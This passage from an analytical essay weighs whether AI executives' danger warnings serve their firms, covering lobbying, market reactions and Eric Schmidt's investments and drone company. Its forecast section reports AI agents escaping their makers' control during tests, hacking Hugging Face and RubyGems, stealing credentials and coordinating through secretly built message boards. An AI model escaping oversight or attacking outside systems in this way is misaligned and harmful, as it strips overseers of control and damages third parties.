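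Restricting the supply of chips would resemble the half-speed rule, and would benefit the leader even more if it already owned a large stock. A limit on how capable or dangerous a model may be would resemble the second rule. In either case, the leader would also lose income from models it could not yet release. A critic who says an executive wants a slowdown to protect his company's lead therefore needs to know which kind of slowdown the executive is asking for, and whether the company earns more from its present models than it expects to earn from the next ones.

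### Strict rules, weak rules or mild ones

In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic supported a law that places the heaviest duties on companies like themselves. If large AI companies mainly wanted to shut out small ones, they would be asking for licences, or for audits of companies of every size. OpenAI and Anthropic would have opposed the bill, as NetChoice did, if they wanted to defeat all regulation.

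OpenAI's conduct fits a third explanation better, that the company prefers mild rules to strict ones. It first backed a bill that would have protected companies from lawsuits if they published safety plans. It then endorsed audits that begin in 2028, with penalties of at most $3 million and no right for private citizens to sue. A company that expects some regulation can gain a lot by supporting a version it can accept, especially if Congress later adopts that version as the national standard.

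Leading the Future looks like an attempt to weaken rules generally. Anthropic is harder to classify. It opposed the liability shield and supported liability for harm to children, which a company seeking only the mildest rules would not do. But it supported a law that resembled its existing practices and asked for changes to the text. It may want fairly demanding rules because it believes the danger is real, because its competitors would struggle with them, or both.

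This evidence comes from public positions, mostly taken in 2026 and mostly in one state. A company can endorse a bill in public after weakening it in private, which would make its support look more generous than it was. The evidence also concerns companies that neither Suleyman nor Schmidt runs. The licences Suleyman proposed would have been stricter than SB 315, so the charge of seeking to shut out rivals fits his book better than it fits OpenAI's and Anthropic's lobbying in Illinois. To show that this was his motive, a critic would need evidence that Inflection or Microsoft had asked legislators for a licence without an exemption for smaller developers.

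## Whether warnings of danger serve as advertising

The hype charge is that an executive who warns that his product is dangerous also persuades customers and investors that it is powerful. This advertising can help his company even if legislators never pass a rule that shuts out its rivals.

### The charge as an argument

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims and turns them into fears. His main target was other critics. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a later essay in which he complained that academics who denounce technology often study hyped inventions that are not yet in wide use. These academics have no AI to sell, so people can evidently exaggerate a technology's power without a commercial motive.

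Other critics blame the companies. The linguist Emily Bender, who wrote *The AI Con* (2025) with the sociologist Alex Hanna, objects to how journalists decide who counts as an expert on AI. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* quotes her and adds that the industry's "boosters" and "doomers" both "proclaim the technology's awesome power". The computer scientist Cal Newport calls the companies' warnings "doom trolling". One of two possible explanations he offers in *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop* is that the companies may want their technology to seem more powerful while they prepare to sell shares to the public, or may hope to attract engineers who already worry about doom.

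The charge rests on three premises:

1. A warning that AI is dangerous implies that it is powerful.
2. Customers and investors pay more for AI that they think is powerful.
3. The executives who give the warnings know this.

Critics conclude that the executives warn in order to sell. If the first two premises alone were true, a warning would be good advertising even when its author sincerely believed it and never thought about sales.

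### Danger, power and price

Most companies do not advertise danger. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport imagines Ford announcing that its trucks burst into flames. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) recalls that the heads of several American cigarette companies met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies instead flood the public with possible future risks.

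An AI system that could help someone design a virus is dangerous because it is capable, and the same ability might be worth a lot to a drug company. Cigarettes and burning trucks are dangerous because of poison or defects, which give nobody a reason to buy them. Most of the warnings in *The Coming Wave* are about dangerous capabilities, so the first premise holds for them. But Suleyman also predicts that the technology will become cheap and spread to almost everyone. Customers who believed him would have little reason to pay a high price for it, and investors little reason to expect lasting profits.

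The second premise is plausible too. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, wrote in the Mint article *The world needs a pro-human AI agenda* that developers gain from the impression that a breakthrough is near, because it helps "to stoke demand and attract investors". However, a company can also create that impression by promising to cure cancer, so those who call the warnings hype need to explain why a warning would work better than a promise.

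The best reason to think warnings can serve as advertising comes from the experiments in which audiences trusted speakers who took an unexpected position. A warning sounds like an admission, so people who don't suspect a sales pitch may believe what it implies about the product more readily than they would believe a boast.

### How investors reacted in September 2026

The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* connects AI companies' warnings with their record fund-raising. A big improvement in the technology could explain both, since it would attract investors and worry safety researchers. Inflection's investors had already committed their money when Suleyman's book appeared.

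The stock market provided a rough test. On Saturday 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the industry to slow the development of its most advanced models for safety, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him. On Monday morning, Nvidia's shares fell by more than 3% and an index of chip companies fell by almost 6%, according to *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026).

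By that day, oil had also passed $108 a barrel, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates. Both would have hurt most companies, but the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was down only 0.6% at its lowest, according to Mint's *US market crash*. Even if chip shares normally moved three times as far as the market, that would explain less than two percentage points of their fall.

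Microsoft's shares rose 1.6%, Alphabet's almost 2% and Meta's about 1.4%. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that if progress slowed, these companies could stop building data centres and collect the income from those they already had. *Anthropic's AI warning may weigh on chip stocks, but trade seen intact* (Burgess, Hsu and Yokoyama, 2026) quotes an investment strategist who also thought a slower pace would help companies make money from what they had built.

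Investors therefore seem to have reacted to the prospect of lower spending, with no sign that the warning made AI look more valuable to them. This weakens the hype charge but strengthens a different suspicion of self-interest, because Suleyman recommended a slowdown in *The Coming Wave* and the company he now works for gained value when other executives asked for one.

The test has two limits. Investors were responding to a proposal to slow down as well as to a warning, and they might react differently to a warning alone. Anthropic and OpenAI also had no publicly traded shares, so the test could not measure how the warning affected the two companies whose leaders were most prominent in giving it.

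Altman said that OpenAI would not offer shares to the public in 2026 because it needed to concentrate on safety. That counts against Newport's suspicion that AI companies spread fear to prepare for a sale of shares. Altman may have had a more self-interested reason for the delay, since Zvi had noted months earlier, in *AI #175*, that the offering might be postponed for lack of demand. But if demand was weak, OpenAI's warnings had not been very effective as advertising.

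### Whether executives believe that danger sells

Evidence for the third premise would be an email, a marketing plan or a former employee's account of one. The critics above rely instead on the executives' apparent incentives. Executives' public statements mostly count against the premise. Reid Hoffman advised Suleyman against dwelling on AI's risks, and Schmidt complains that the industry markets its benefits badly.

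Companies also sometimes pass up chances to publicise danger. In summer 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked RubyGems, a store of code that many programmers use. The researchers who discovered the attack said the agents uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal passwords and other credentials. OpenAI insisted that the agents' actions were "benign", according to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. A company that thought danger was good for sales would have been less eager to play this down, though OpenAI may think that warnings of a future catastrophe impress customers while a real break-in frightens them.

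Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) gives a simpler explanation of the warnings. AI companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and have early training data on later models months in advance. Their staff may sound more alarmed than outsiders because they have seen more. Some also act on that alarm in ways that hurt their employer. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", an accusation unlikely to help either company recruit engineers.

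### Extinction warnings and present harms

Critics also say that talk of extinction helps the industry by distracting people from the harm AI does now. An opinion article in Undark asks why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork" and suggests that pointing to a hypothetical threat costs companies much less than dealing with immediate ones.

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this distraction occurs. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The researchers then measured how much participants worried about different risks.

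The catastrophic headlines made people worry more about catastrophe, but not less about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Overall, participants were much more concerned about the present harms than about catastrophe. Hoes called extinction warnings "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that any bias she had would have favoured the opposite finding.

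The experiments are good evidence about individual readers but weaker evidence about institutions. A person can add a new worry without giving up an old one, whereas a legislature has limited time to debate AI. If a committee spends its hearings on extinction, it may never reach a bill on biased hiring software, even if every member cares about both.

The experiments also did not test the hype charge directly, since worrying about catastrophe is different from being willing to buy. Researchers could show participants the same headlines and ask how much they would pay for an AI subscription, or how they would divide $1,000 between an AI fund and an ordinary one. If the catastrophic headlines raised these amounts more than the headlines about benefits did, critics would have the evidence they now lack.

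### The cost of public fear

If warnings make the public hostile to AI, they could cost companies more than they bring in. A Gallup survey in May 2026 found that 71% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area, according to Platformer. Fortune (2026) reports that opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, and that 64% of respondents to a later Reuters/Ipsos survey did not think it was good to build them rapidly.

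Extinction warnings are probably not the main cause of the backlash. In the same survey, 77% were worried about higher electricity prices, and Axios notes that much of the backlash had centred on problems such as power bills, lost jobs and deepfakes. This fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people worry more about present harms.

Amodei has denied that warnings from people like him turned the public against AI. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), he blamed "a crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the technology industry that goes back decades. He has an obvious interest in this answer, though the polls on data centres give it some support. He also said that a glitzy campaign about AI's benefits would fail because most people now find such promises deceptive. If he is right, companies could have a commercial reason to sound worried, because they would lose less trust that way.

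The political risk of warnings is easier to see. In 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that AI could soon outperform the best humans in nearly every field and that humanity might lose control of it. His post gives critics a strong example of a warning that also advertises AI's power. But Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded by calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. A ban would cost Meta far more than the post could earn it, although Wang may have thought a ban unlikely.

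### Checking the forecasts

Readers can also check whether the warnings have come true without knowing the motives behind them. Suleyman's forecasts are easier to check than those in *Genesis*, which one reviewer found abstract and vague. The table compares four warnings or predictions from *The Coming Wave*, and one he made later, with events up to late 2026.

| Forecast | What had happened by late 2026 | Result |
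|---|---|---|
| AI systems will act with growing autonomy and be hard to control | Agents from three companies broke out of tests and hacked outside targets | Came true |
| Small groups will use AI for cyberattacks as damaging as an army | AI agents carried out serious attacks, but large companies had built and run them | Partly came true |
| Small groups will be able to cause a biological catastrophe | No such catastrophe | Unresolved |
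| An AI will pass the "modern Turing test" by making $1 million | Insiders worried about AI-run businesses | Not shown |
| AI will fully automate most white-collar tasks in 12 to 18 months (February 2026) | Suleyman had softened the forecast | Not due until 2027 |

The forecast about autonomy has held up best. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the company's control during a test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to The Nation, independent researchers found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated the attack through message boards they had built in secret. Anthropic then disclosed four similar hacks, and Meta disclosed one. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", though The Nation adds that the agents showed no superhuman intelligence. Outsiders investigated the largest attack and discovered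 others, so the evidence that the agents acted outside their makers' control does not depend on an executive's word.

Suleyman deserves only some of the credit for warning of the danger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned of uncontrollable AI in *Superintelligence* in 2014, so readers did not need an insider to tell them about it.

The same attacks fit Suleyman's warning about small groups less well. The attackers were not a few people with a laptop, and they did far less damage than an army could. Worse attacks may follow. Garton Ash (2026), in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, quotes Jen Easterly, a former head of the American government's cybersecurity agency, who expected a "very significant event" affecting critical infrastructure within four to six months. He quoted her in August, so her forecast runs until about February 2027.

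The lack of a catastrophe is very weak evidence that Suleyman was wrong about biology. If the true risk were 2% a year, the chance of three years without a catastrophe would still be about 94%. A reader who thought there was a 30% chance that the risk was this high, and otherwise thought it negligible, should lower that estimate only to about 29% after three years without a catastrophe, and to 26% after ten. A warning about a rare disaster can therefore stay respectable for a long time whether or not it is right, and an executive who gives one takes little risk with his reputation.

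Suleyman's modern Turing test, which is whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1 million by selling things online, is much more precise than Alan Turing's original, which was whether a machine could pass for a human in conversation. According to 3DTested's *Microsoft’s AI boss says AI can replace every white-collar job*, Suleyman coined the term "artificial capable intelligence" for the stage between large language models and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Pariser (2026) reported in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* that people at a conference of AI insiders in Berkeley in autumn 2026 were beginning to worry about "autonomous rogue corporations". To show that an AI had passed Suleyman's test, somebody would have to produce accounts for the $1 million and prove that people had not done the important work.

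### Suleyman's white-collar forecast

In February 2026, Suleyman told the *Financial Times* that most tasks done by lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff would be "fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was more cautious and expected new and more demanding tasks to replace the automated ones.

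The hype charge fits this forecast better than it fits anything in *The Coming Wave*. In the same interview, Suleyman said that Microsoft expected "professional-grade AGI" to win it a large share of the business market, according to Thubron's *AI could wipe out most white-collar jobs within 12 months*. A warning to office workers that software will soon do their work is also a promise to their employers. Many employers were ready to believe it. IBTimes UK's *99% of CEOs Expect AI Layoffs by 2028* (2026) reports that 99% of chief executives surveyed by the consulting firm Mercer expected AI to reduce their workforce within two years.

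Suleyman softened the forecast on a podcast in June, saying he now expected AI to help white-collar workers complete tasks rather than replace their roles (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*). Altman had admitted in May that his "intuitions were just off" about how quickly entry-level office jobs would disappear.

Suleyman's June statement was a real retreat from his February one, though the two conflict less than the headlines about them did. In February he spoke mainly of tasks, and many reports turned this into a forecast about jobs. A lawyer might let AI do all her research and drafting and still be employed to advise clients and argue in court. But he said AI would soon do "most, if not all" professional tasks at a human level, which would leave her very little to do.

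Suleyman went further in a post introducing *The Humanist Review*, a magazine that Microsoft AI first published in July 2026. The post summarised an essay by Acemoglu, who expects AI to replace only about 5% of what people do over ten years. He estimates that AI will be able to automate simple office and cognitive tasks making up about 20% of work in the American economy, and that companies will automate a quarter of these within a decade, according to Inc. Russia. Suleyman had forecast the automation of most office tasks, including difficult ones, in a year and a half. Business Today's *AI won’t take your job anytime soon* notes that Acemoglu calls his figure "no more than a guesstimate". Suleyman may not fully share the view he summarised, but his post also described public concern about jobs as "overblown", according to Rediff's *AI may replace only 5% of human work over next decade*.

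A critic can explain the retreat as salesmanship too. Microsoft sells its Copilot assistant to companies, whose office staff may resist using a tool that its maker expects to replace them. Alarm might have attracted employers in February, but by June Microsoft might have had more to gain from reassuring their staff. Suleyman may also have noticed that offices were changing more slowly than he had expected. The public statements fit both explanations, so they cannot show that he made either forecast to sell software.

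The February forecast will be easier to check. Researchers could list the tasks that a sample of lawyers and accountants did that month, then count how many of those tasks their firms had handed over entirely to AI by August 2027.

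## Schmidt's investments and government posts

Schmidt has the best documented conflict of interest among the technology executives who wrote AI risk books, because he advised the American government on AI while investing in companies that could sell the technology. Suleyman had a company to protect when he wrote *The Coming Wave*, but he held no comparable public office.

Some critics accuse Schmidt of using warnings about China to steer public money towards his own companies. Others object that he was investing in Chinese AI while giving them. Judging either accusation requires knowing what he owned and when.

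### Posts, investments and books by date

The earliest dates in the table come from the Berggruen Institute's biography *Eric E. Schmidt* and from *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022). Winters was a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American non-profit that campaigns for privacy.

| Date | Public roles and books | Investments and company posts |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–17 | Member of the President's council of science advisers | Chief executive of Google until 2011, later executive chairman |
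| 2017 | | Co-founds Schmidt Futures, which funds scientists and entrepreneurs |
| 2019 | Chairs the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, and the National Security Commission on AI | His foundation puts nearly $17 million into a fund that invests in China |
| March 2021 | The commission publishes its final report | His venture capital firm backs companies with federal contracts |
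| October 2021 | Launches the Special Competitive Studies Project | |
| November 2021 | *The Age of AI* | Owns about 1% of Google's stock |
| Early 2022 | | Invests in Inflection AI and in SandboxAQ |
| May 2023 | Testifies to a House committee on China | Lists posts at four companies |
| 2023 | | Invests in Inflection again and founds a drone company |
| November 2024 | *Genesis* | The drone company's interceptors are already in use in Ukraine |
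| July 2025 | | Signs a drone agreement with Ukraine as chief executive of Swift Beat |
| May 2026 | | His drone company wins a Pentagon contract worth up to $500 million |
| October 2026 | | The Pentagon orders 8,000 attack drones from it |

Schmidt's investments in AI overlapped with his work on the commission and on both books. The drone company dates from two years after *The Age of AI*, so it cannot explain anything in that book. He had owned it for about a year when *Genesis* appeared.

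### Investments during the commission years

The commission's final report recommended much more federal spending on AI. Northrop (2022) wrote in *The Bridge Builder*, a profile of Schmidt, that rivalry with China "animated much of its final report". Many people in Washington took the report as a wake-up call.

In October 2022, CNBC and the news site Protocol each published an investigation of Schmidt's holdings during those years. Senator Elizabeth Warren drew on both that December in a letter to Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin. According to Warren (2022), Protocol found that Schmidt and his business partners had invested more than $2 billion in companies focused on AI. His venture capital firm, Innovation Endeavors, had backed companies that won federal contracts worth millions of dollars, and some of the investments and awards came while he chaired the two bodies.

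One of these companies was Rebellion Defense, which makes AI for the military. The Air Force selected it to receive up to $950 million for work on a system that sends information to forces on the battlefield, though the company may have earned far less. Another, Duality Technologies, won contracts from the Pentagon's research agency while Schmidt was chairing the commission.

CNBC reported that Schmidt had also invested personally in Beacon, which uses AI to manage freight. He had told the government about Beacon, but the public connected it with his commission work only later. When MIT Sloan introduced a conversation with him in 2022, it mentioned that he had drawn attention for not publicly disclosing several such investments. The total number is uncertain. PYMNTS's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy* cites another outlet's count of at least 57 AI companies,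 but this includes companies backed by funds in which he only had a stake.

Warren concluded that Schmidt had "a clear conflict of interest". By Thompson's definition, she was right. The commission wanted federal spending on AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026, and some of this money could have gone to companies he had invested in. He also had influence over spending. By his own account, the commission helped get one bill "modified by $200 billion".

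She did not show that Schmidt broke the law, and her letter mostly questions whether the Defense Department had enforced its own rules. Members of these advisory bodies may not take part "personally and substantially" in a "particular matter" that affects their finances. Advice to award Rebellion a contract would clearly count. A recommendation that the whole government spend more on AI, which the chairman of a national commission might make, may be too general to count, even though it could be worth more to an investor with stakes in dozens of AI companies.

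Warren asked the department whether Schmidt had received any waivers, whether it had asked any members to sell investments, and whether anyone had advised him to stand aside because of Beacon. The answers would be better evidence about his conduct than a longer list of his investments.

She also revived an older complaint. In 2019, ProPublica reported that Schmidt's seat on the Defense Innovation Board had let him learn how the Pentagon used image-recognition software, and that Google won a $17 million subcontract for such software a year later. The timing is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that he passed any information to Google.

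### What Schmidt told Congress

In May 2023, Schmidt testified to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party as chair of the Special Competitive Studies Project. The committee requires its witnesses to complete a disclosure form. Schmidt, in *Witness Disclosure Requirement*, named four companies among those he served as a director, officer or adviser:

- Hillspire, his family's investment office
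- SandboxAQ, a company working on AI and quantum technology that came out of Google's parent, Alphabet
- Civis Analytics, a data company he helped to found
- Rebellion Defense

Schmidt also said he had "numerous investments", some held passively through funds that other people managed. Lying on the form, as in sworn testimony, can carry a penalty, so its list deserves more trust than a book jacket biography.

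The form's questions are narrow, however. Schmidt answered "None" when asked about federal contracts, but the question covered only himself and the Special Competitive Studies Project, so it excluded Rebellion's contracts. He also answered "None" when asked about payments from agents of China and other foreign adversaries. That question covered money received by organisations that paid him more than $10,000 a year, not money his foundation put into a Chinese fund. His answers could therefore be accurate and still leave committee members unaware of what he had at stake.

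The public has seen even less of the financial disclosure Schmidt gave the government when he joined the commission. According to Winters, it ran to 38 pages, far longer than those of the other commissioners, and the government withheld all of it when EPIC asked for the commission's records. Without it, readers of the commission's report could not check for conflicts of interest the way officials could.

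### The commission's emails

EPIC sued the commission for its records, and a court ordered it to open its meetings and files. The emails EPIC obtained include a small set that Schmidt sent or received between May and September 2019. They contain his private comments on a draft that the commission's executive director saw as the basis for its interim report to Congress that November.

Schmidt's comments on the draft were a good opportunity to exaggerate the threat from China, but three of them made America's position look stronger than the staff had described it. He disagreed with the draft's claim that the United States was not leading in genomics, and he doubted that commercial research was growing at the expense of basic research. He accepted that some foreign students would take knowledge home, but argued that the benefits of openness greatly outweighed the losses. He did write, however,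 that some of the most innovative uses of AI would appear in China first, because it had few regulations and a large, forgiving market for start-ups.

Other suggestions were closer to his interests. He wanted the commission to mention specialised AI chips and the possibility of using quantum computers to train AI. Google, in which he owned shares, was working on both, and by 2022 he was a founding investor in SandboxAQ. He also wrote that much depended on large investments in chip factories, and that the country needed a disaster plan in case it lost its overseas supply of chips.

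Congress later subsidised American chip-making through the CHIPS Act. Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* argues that Schmidt and his proxies played a major role in shaping the law, which could directly benefit his investments. The 2019 email is evidence that he already favoured American chip-making three years before the law passed. Self-interest may have motivated his advice, but worry about relying on one firm in Taiwan for chips would explain it just as well.

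In September 2019, the staff sent Schmidt talking points that called federal funding for AI research "inadequate for the challenge". He approved them and asked for two additions, including the point that military strategy would have to change completely in a world with no time to react. The staff had asked for more money before he commented, so the emails do not support the idea that he alone pushed for more funding.

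Schmidt's own investments never come up in these emails. This is only weak evidence in his favour, because few people would write to government staff about their shares, and the emails cover less than five months of a commission that lasted until 2021.

### Money in Chinese AI

The investments of Schmidt's foundation fit poorly with the charge that he warned about China for money. The Tech Transparency Project, a group that monitors technology companies, reported in *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* (2024) that the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation had put nearly $17 million into Gaoling Feeder in 2019. Gaoling Feeder passes investors' money to a larger fund run by Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity firm with many AI companies in its portfolio. Hillhouse had also led a $55 million investment in Yitu, a company whose facial recognition technology China's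 Ministry of Public Security uses.

In its final report two years later, the commission called Hillhouse a "$60 billion behemoth" and an example of what the West faced. The foundation valued its stake at more than $16 million in its latest tax filing at the time of the investigation. Bloomberg had earlier reported that another Schmidt foundation held shares in the Chinese technology companies Tencent and Alibaba.

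American restrictions on Chinese AI would probably have reduced the value of all these holdings. The Chinese investments gave Schmidt a financial reason to reassure Congress about China, so his warnings went against this part of his interests, much as Suleyman's proposal to tax capital went against Suleyman's own.

But the Chinese stake was far too small to outweigh his interest in Google. Alphabet was worth well over $1 trillion in 2021, so Schmidt's stake of about 1% was worth more than $10 billion, hundreds of times as much as the foundation's stake. If the Hillhouse investment had lost half its value, the foundation would have lost about $8.5 million. Schmidt would have gained more than that from a 0.1% rise in Google's share price. He also couldn't spend the foundation's money on himself.

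The Tech Transparency Project treats the investment as evidence of double dealing, since Schmidt was publicly warning about an industry that his foundation was helping to finance. This charge of hypocrisy is hard to reconcile with the charge that his warnings served his investments. A critic could consistently say that he profited from both American fear and Chinese growth, but would need to show that he planned both. Managers could equally have made the investment as they spread the foundation's money around the world, without considering his speeches.

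The project also suggests that Chinese AI companies may indirectly fund the Special Competitive Studies Project, a programme of the same foundation. This is possible but minor. In the latest filing, the stake was worth slightly less than the foundation had paid for it, so it had not yet produced a profit to spend unless the fund had paid out money in between.

A more serious allegation concerns government staff. In September 2019, an employee of Schmidt Futures emailed the commission's research director about people Schmidt might meet to discuss AI "in a personal capacity" on a trip to China that November. The director agreed to help, and the Schmidt Futures employee then assigned tasks, including writing a page on interesting companies in Beijing. The Tech Transparency Project points out that commission members could not use staff time for personal purposes.

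The emails do not show whom the staff recommended, and the government blacked out the names of the people who received the tasks. On the trip, Schmidt did meet several people with stakes in Chinese AI, including the investor Kai-Fu Lee. According to a Chinese university's summary of another meeting, he told a former deputy foreign minister that America should treat China as a competitor, not an enemy. The Special Competitive Studies Project declined to comment on the investigation, and Schmidt Futures did not respond.

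### The drone business

Schmidt's drone company has a clearer connection to national security than a small stake in a software start-up. It began in 2023 as White Stork, after he met Ukrainian officials, and later became Project Eagle and then Perennial Autonomy. TechRadar's *US drone company owned by Google's former CEO* describes him as its founder and funder.

Perennial developed the Merops interceptor for Ukraine to use against Shaheds, the Iranian-designed attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. Merops had destroyed more than 4,000 Russian drones since mid-2024, according to company figures reported by DefenseScoop. An interceptor costs about $15,000 and a Shahed $30,000 to $50,000, according to Military Times' *Pentagon inks $500 million deal with Perennial Autonomy for counter-drone tech* (2026).

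In July 2025, Schmidt signed a memorandum with Ukraine's defence minister as chief executive of Swift Beat, an American company that makes AI-guided drones. Swift Beat promised Ukraine hundreds of thousands of drones that year, including interceptor, reconnaissance and medium-range strike models. It agreed to supply them at cost, according to the President of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Swift Beat Sign Memorandum to Expand Production of Unmanned Systems* (2025).

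On those terms, Swift Beat would make no direct profit from the sales, and a critic who cites the Ukrainian agreement as proof of profiteering has to account for that. But a company that sells at cost can still benefit from a war, because it learns what works and can tell other customers that soldiers have used its products. When Perennial won a Pentagon contract in May 2026, it said the award validated its technology's reliability in "the world's most actively contested environments".

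That three-year contract covered the Merops interceptor, the small Bumblebee interceptor and the Hornet strike drone. News reports valued it at $500 million, but the Pentagon called this a ceiling. At $15,000 each, the full amount would buy about 33,000 Merops interceptors. By 8 July, the Pentagon had not placed any orders under the contract, according to *JIATF 401 evaluating production decision for air-to-air interceptor* (Roaten, 2026). The Pentagon had separately paid for tests of Bumblebee through a $5.2 million contract.

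That autumn, the Pentagon placed a firmer order with Perennial, for 8,000 drones, after the company came first in the long-range category of a competition for cheap attack drones (Terrill, 2026, *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition*). The competition did not allow Chinese-made parts. A month earlier, most of the start-ups competing for $300 million in contracts had failed to meet this requirement, according to The Information's *Drone Startups Backed By Eric Schmidt and the Trump Family*.

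A rule against Chinese parts gives Schmidt a direct financial reason to want American technology kept separate from China's. His foundation's Chinese investments had given him a small reason to want the opposite. But he had been warning about China since at least 2019, four years before he founded his drone company, so the company cannot explain why he began. The concerns he was voicing may have led him into the drone business.

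In 2019, Schmidt also privately told the commission's staff that, because AI was unreliable, they should always say that people would have to supervise it. The War Department said in May 2026 that soldiers would keep the authority to decide when Perennial's systems use lethal force. In October, however, Perennial praised its attack drones for "precise, autonomous engagement". The two statements may be compatible, since a drone can find its own way to a target that a soldier has chosen. To check whether Perennial's drones meet Schmidt's standard, an investigator would need to know what a soldier can still stop after launch.

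### Confirmed and reported holdings

Critics often list everything Schmidt is said to own together, although the evidence for some items is much better than for others. In the table, "confirmed" means Schmidt, the company or an official record supports the claim, and "reported" means the claim depends on a journalist or a campaign group.

| Holding or post | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Posts at Hillspire, SandboxAQ, Civis Analytics and Rebellion Defense | Schmidt's House form | Confirmed, as of May 2023 |
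| Investment in Inflection AI | The company's announcement | Confirmed, amount unknown |
| Chief executive of Swift Beat | The Ukrainian government | Confirmed, as of July 2025 |
| His foundation's stake in the Hillhouse feeder fund | Tax filings that the Tech Transparency Project found | Confirmed |
| Founder of Perennial Autonomy | Terrill, Military Times and TechRadar | Reported, size of stake unknown |
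| About 1% of Google in 2021 | Henwood | Reported |
| A fifth of the hedge fund D. E. Shaw, and a stake in the start-up Abacus.AI | Winters | Reported |
| Stake in Duality Technologies through Innovation Endeavors | Protocol, cited by Warren | Reported |
| Personal investment in Beacon | CNBC, cited by Warren | Reported |
| Another Schmidt foundation's shares in Tencent and Alibaba | Bloomberg, cited by the Tech Transparency Project | Reported |

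Reported holdings can be reliable. Three publications agree that Schmidt founded Perennial, and a company's share filings could settle the figure for Google. The size of his stakes is a bigger problem. Schmidt's form confirms that he had a post at Rebellion, but he would have had to list it whether he was an adviser with no shares or owned a third of the company. Without knowing the size of each stake, critics can show that he had conflicts of interest but can seldom show which mattered most.

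### Whether government needs advisers from industry

Schmidt's defenders can reply that a government cannot get good advice on AI from people who have never built it. Schmidt himself has made a stronger argument. Hetzner (2023) reported in *Fortune* in May that Schmidt wanted the government to leave AI regulation to the big technology companies, because nobody outside the industry could understand what was possible. Warren accepts the milder argument and acknowledges in her letter that advisory boards can give federal agencies valuable advice.

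The 2019 emails support the milder version too. Schmidt pointed out that artificially generated training data could reduce China's advantage in data, and that states and terrorists might misuse programs that generate realistic images. He also corrected the staff's technical errors. Without someone like him, the commission would probably have written a worse report.

However, the government could have used his knowledge without making him chairman. He could have testified, commented on drafts or served as an ordinary member while someone with fewer investments decided what the commission would recommend. According to Winters, executives of Google, Oracle and Amazon were already on the commission, so it had other people from the industry. Winters would rather have Congress pay for more expertise inside the government, so that it depends less on outsiders with conflicts of interest.

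The usual remedies also work poorly for an investor like Schmidt. An adviser with shares in one company can leave the room when that company comes up. Someone with stakes across the AI industry could not do this on a commission about AI, because almost every recommendation would affect something he owned. Publishing his 38-page disclosure would have helped readers judge the report, although the coin-jar experiments suggest they might have discounted his advice too little. He could have sold his AI investments or put them in a trust he did not control, but this would have been a large sacrifice for a part-time post, and he might have declined to be chairman if the government had required it.

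### Where the books and the holdings meet

Schmidt's books align most closely with his holdings when they present AI as a national contest in which large companies' computing power counts as critical infrastructure. When *The Age of AI* appeared, Schmidt owned a large stake in one of those companies and had backed a defence contractor, so readers had good reason to look for independent support for this claim in particular.

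His opposition to regulation also matches his investments, though he expressed it more strongly outside the books. According to the Tech Transparency Project, a month after *The Age of AI* was published he asked in an interview, "Why don’t we wait until something bad happens", and argued that rules would slow American companies down while China moved ahead. In 2023, he opposed a proposed six-month pause in developing new AI models because it would "simply benefit China". He was then an investor in Inflection, which was building such models and would have had to stop for six months.

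The warning in *Genesis* about a few overly powerful corporations goes against Schmidt's financial interest in Google. His fear that AI will make war too fast for human judgement is harder to classify, because it could help sell defensive drones or lead to treaties that ban some of the weapons his company makes. He had raised the same fear with the commission's staff in 2019, long before his company had drones to sell.

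Schmidt's view of those treaties deserves more suspicion. He called for accords on military AI in 2021, then founded a drone company that a strict treaty could damage, and later doubted in *Genesis* that such agreements would be easy. But Mundie, who disclosed no interest in drones, shared these doubts. Much of the 2021 book's faith in diplomacy may also have come from Kissinger, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave even people with no investments in drones a reason to lose that faith.

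## Schmidt's statements since Genesis

Schmidt's investments show what he could gain from his warnings, but not whether he stood by them. Readers can judge that by comparing the warnings in *Genesis* with the many things he has said and written about AI since the book came out in November 2024.

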